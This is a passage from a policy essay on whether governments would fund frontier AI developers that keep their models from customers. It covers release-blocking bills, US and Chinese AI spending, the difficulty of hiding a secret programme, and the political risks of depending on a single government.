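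Recent proposals mostly concern stopping releases. A Senate draft of September 2026 would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Anthropic also wants the government to have this power, provided that it follows a fair and open process. A block on releases would still let a developer use its model internally, so it could force a company that wants to sell its model to withhold it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions bipartisan support for broader frameworks, which range from compulsory kill switches to bans on superintelligence. Such a ban could stop a developer whether or not it sells its models.

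### What the United States and China pay for

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. By the end of 2025 the government had funded much smaller efforts. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together, the four contracts would have paid for about 16 days of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to build AI tools for science using federal data and the national laboratories. Its early grants totalled roughly $320 million. Stargate, the $500 billion data centre project that Trump announced at the White House in January 2025, relies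 on private money.

China supports its AI industry more directly. It set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in January 2025. City governments have bought stakes in Zhipu and helped companies pay for computing. But the national fund is smaller than Anthropic's computing bill for half a year, and it has to serve the whole industry. DeepSeek is a rare example of a developer started with trading profits, which came from its founder's hedge fund.

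Most of the leading Chinese developers also publish their models' parameters, so China's support is not an example of a state backing developers that withhold their models. Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed, but it sells access to them. Publishing makes sense for developers that lack the chips to serve the world, because other companies can run the models and improve them. If one of these developers moved far ahead, the Chinese government might want it to stop publishing. The developer would then have to replace whatever income or knowledge it had gained from publishing.

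None of these programmes pays for a frontier developer that keeps its models from customers. A secret programme could exist, since governments can hide spending and results, but one at the frontier would be hard to conceal. Anthropic's research and internal use would cost about $77 billion a year from late 2027, roughly the 2024 budget of the whole US national intelligence programme ($76.5 billion). Someone would also notice the data centres, the chip orders and the missing researchers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission.

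A smaller secret programme would be easier to hide, especially if it started from a private developer's model. A state could obtain such a model by contract or theft and train it further for intelligence work. The result might be better at hacking than any model on sale, even if the programme was not ahead in AI generally, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

### Whether state money would help

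The argument for state backing is that the developer would not need customers' money. The wartime secrecy orders offer some support for this, since they did no detectable damage to firms with government research contracts.

Sceptics reply that a government is a difficult customer. American defence agencies start planning a budget about two years before they spend it. At its recent pace, Anthropic's spending on computing would grow sixteenfold in that time. The Defense Department's chip programme of the 1980s also shows that paying for a technology doesn't guarantee that cautious officials will use it. Agencies can avoid some of these problems with flexible contracts, as the Pentagon did when it hired OpenAI for $200 million in 2025, but a flexible contract for $77 billion would be harder to defend.

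Secrecy would also shrink the pool of researchers. Jobs with access to classified information usually require American citizenship, and many researchers at American developers are foreign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer lost 40% of its researchers, and that research speed rises with the square root of their number. Its research would then run at 77% of its old speed, which would cancel the gain of 1.2 to 1.3 times that it might get from moving its serving chips to research. A government can relax such rules, as the Manhattan Project showed by relying heavily on scientists who had fled Europe. Doing so carries a security risk, since one of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

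Political dependence may be the most serious problem for a state-backed developer that does not sell. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist. Anthropic could refuse because it had many other customers, the five largest of which supplied only about a quarter of its revenue. Such a developer would depend on one government for nearly everything.

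That government can also change. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Democrats won majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November 2026, and incoming committee leaders promised to investigate AI companies. A secret programme that needed tens of billions of dollars a year would have to persuade each new Congress to support it without showing the public what it had built.

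Governments may prefer an arrangement cheaper than a takeover, in which developers keep selling and officials get the best models early. Google gave the US government Gemini 4 Argon before offering it to general customers, and in late June the government decided who could have Mythos 5. Taking over a developer would also let the government direct its research and keep its models from everyone else, but the government would then have to replace the revenue from customers.
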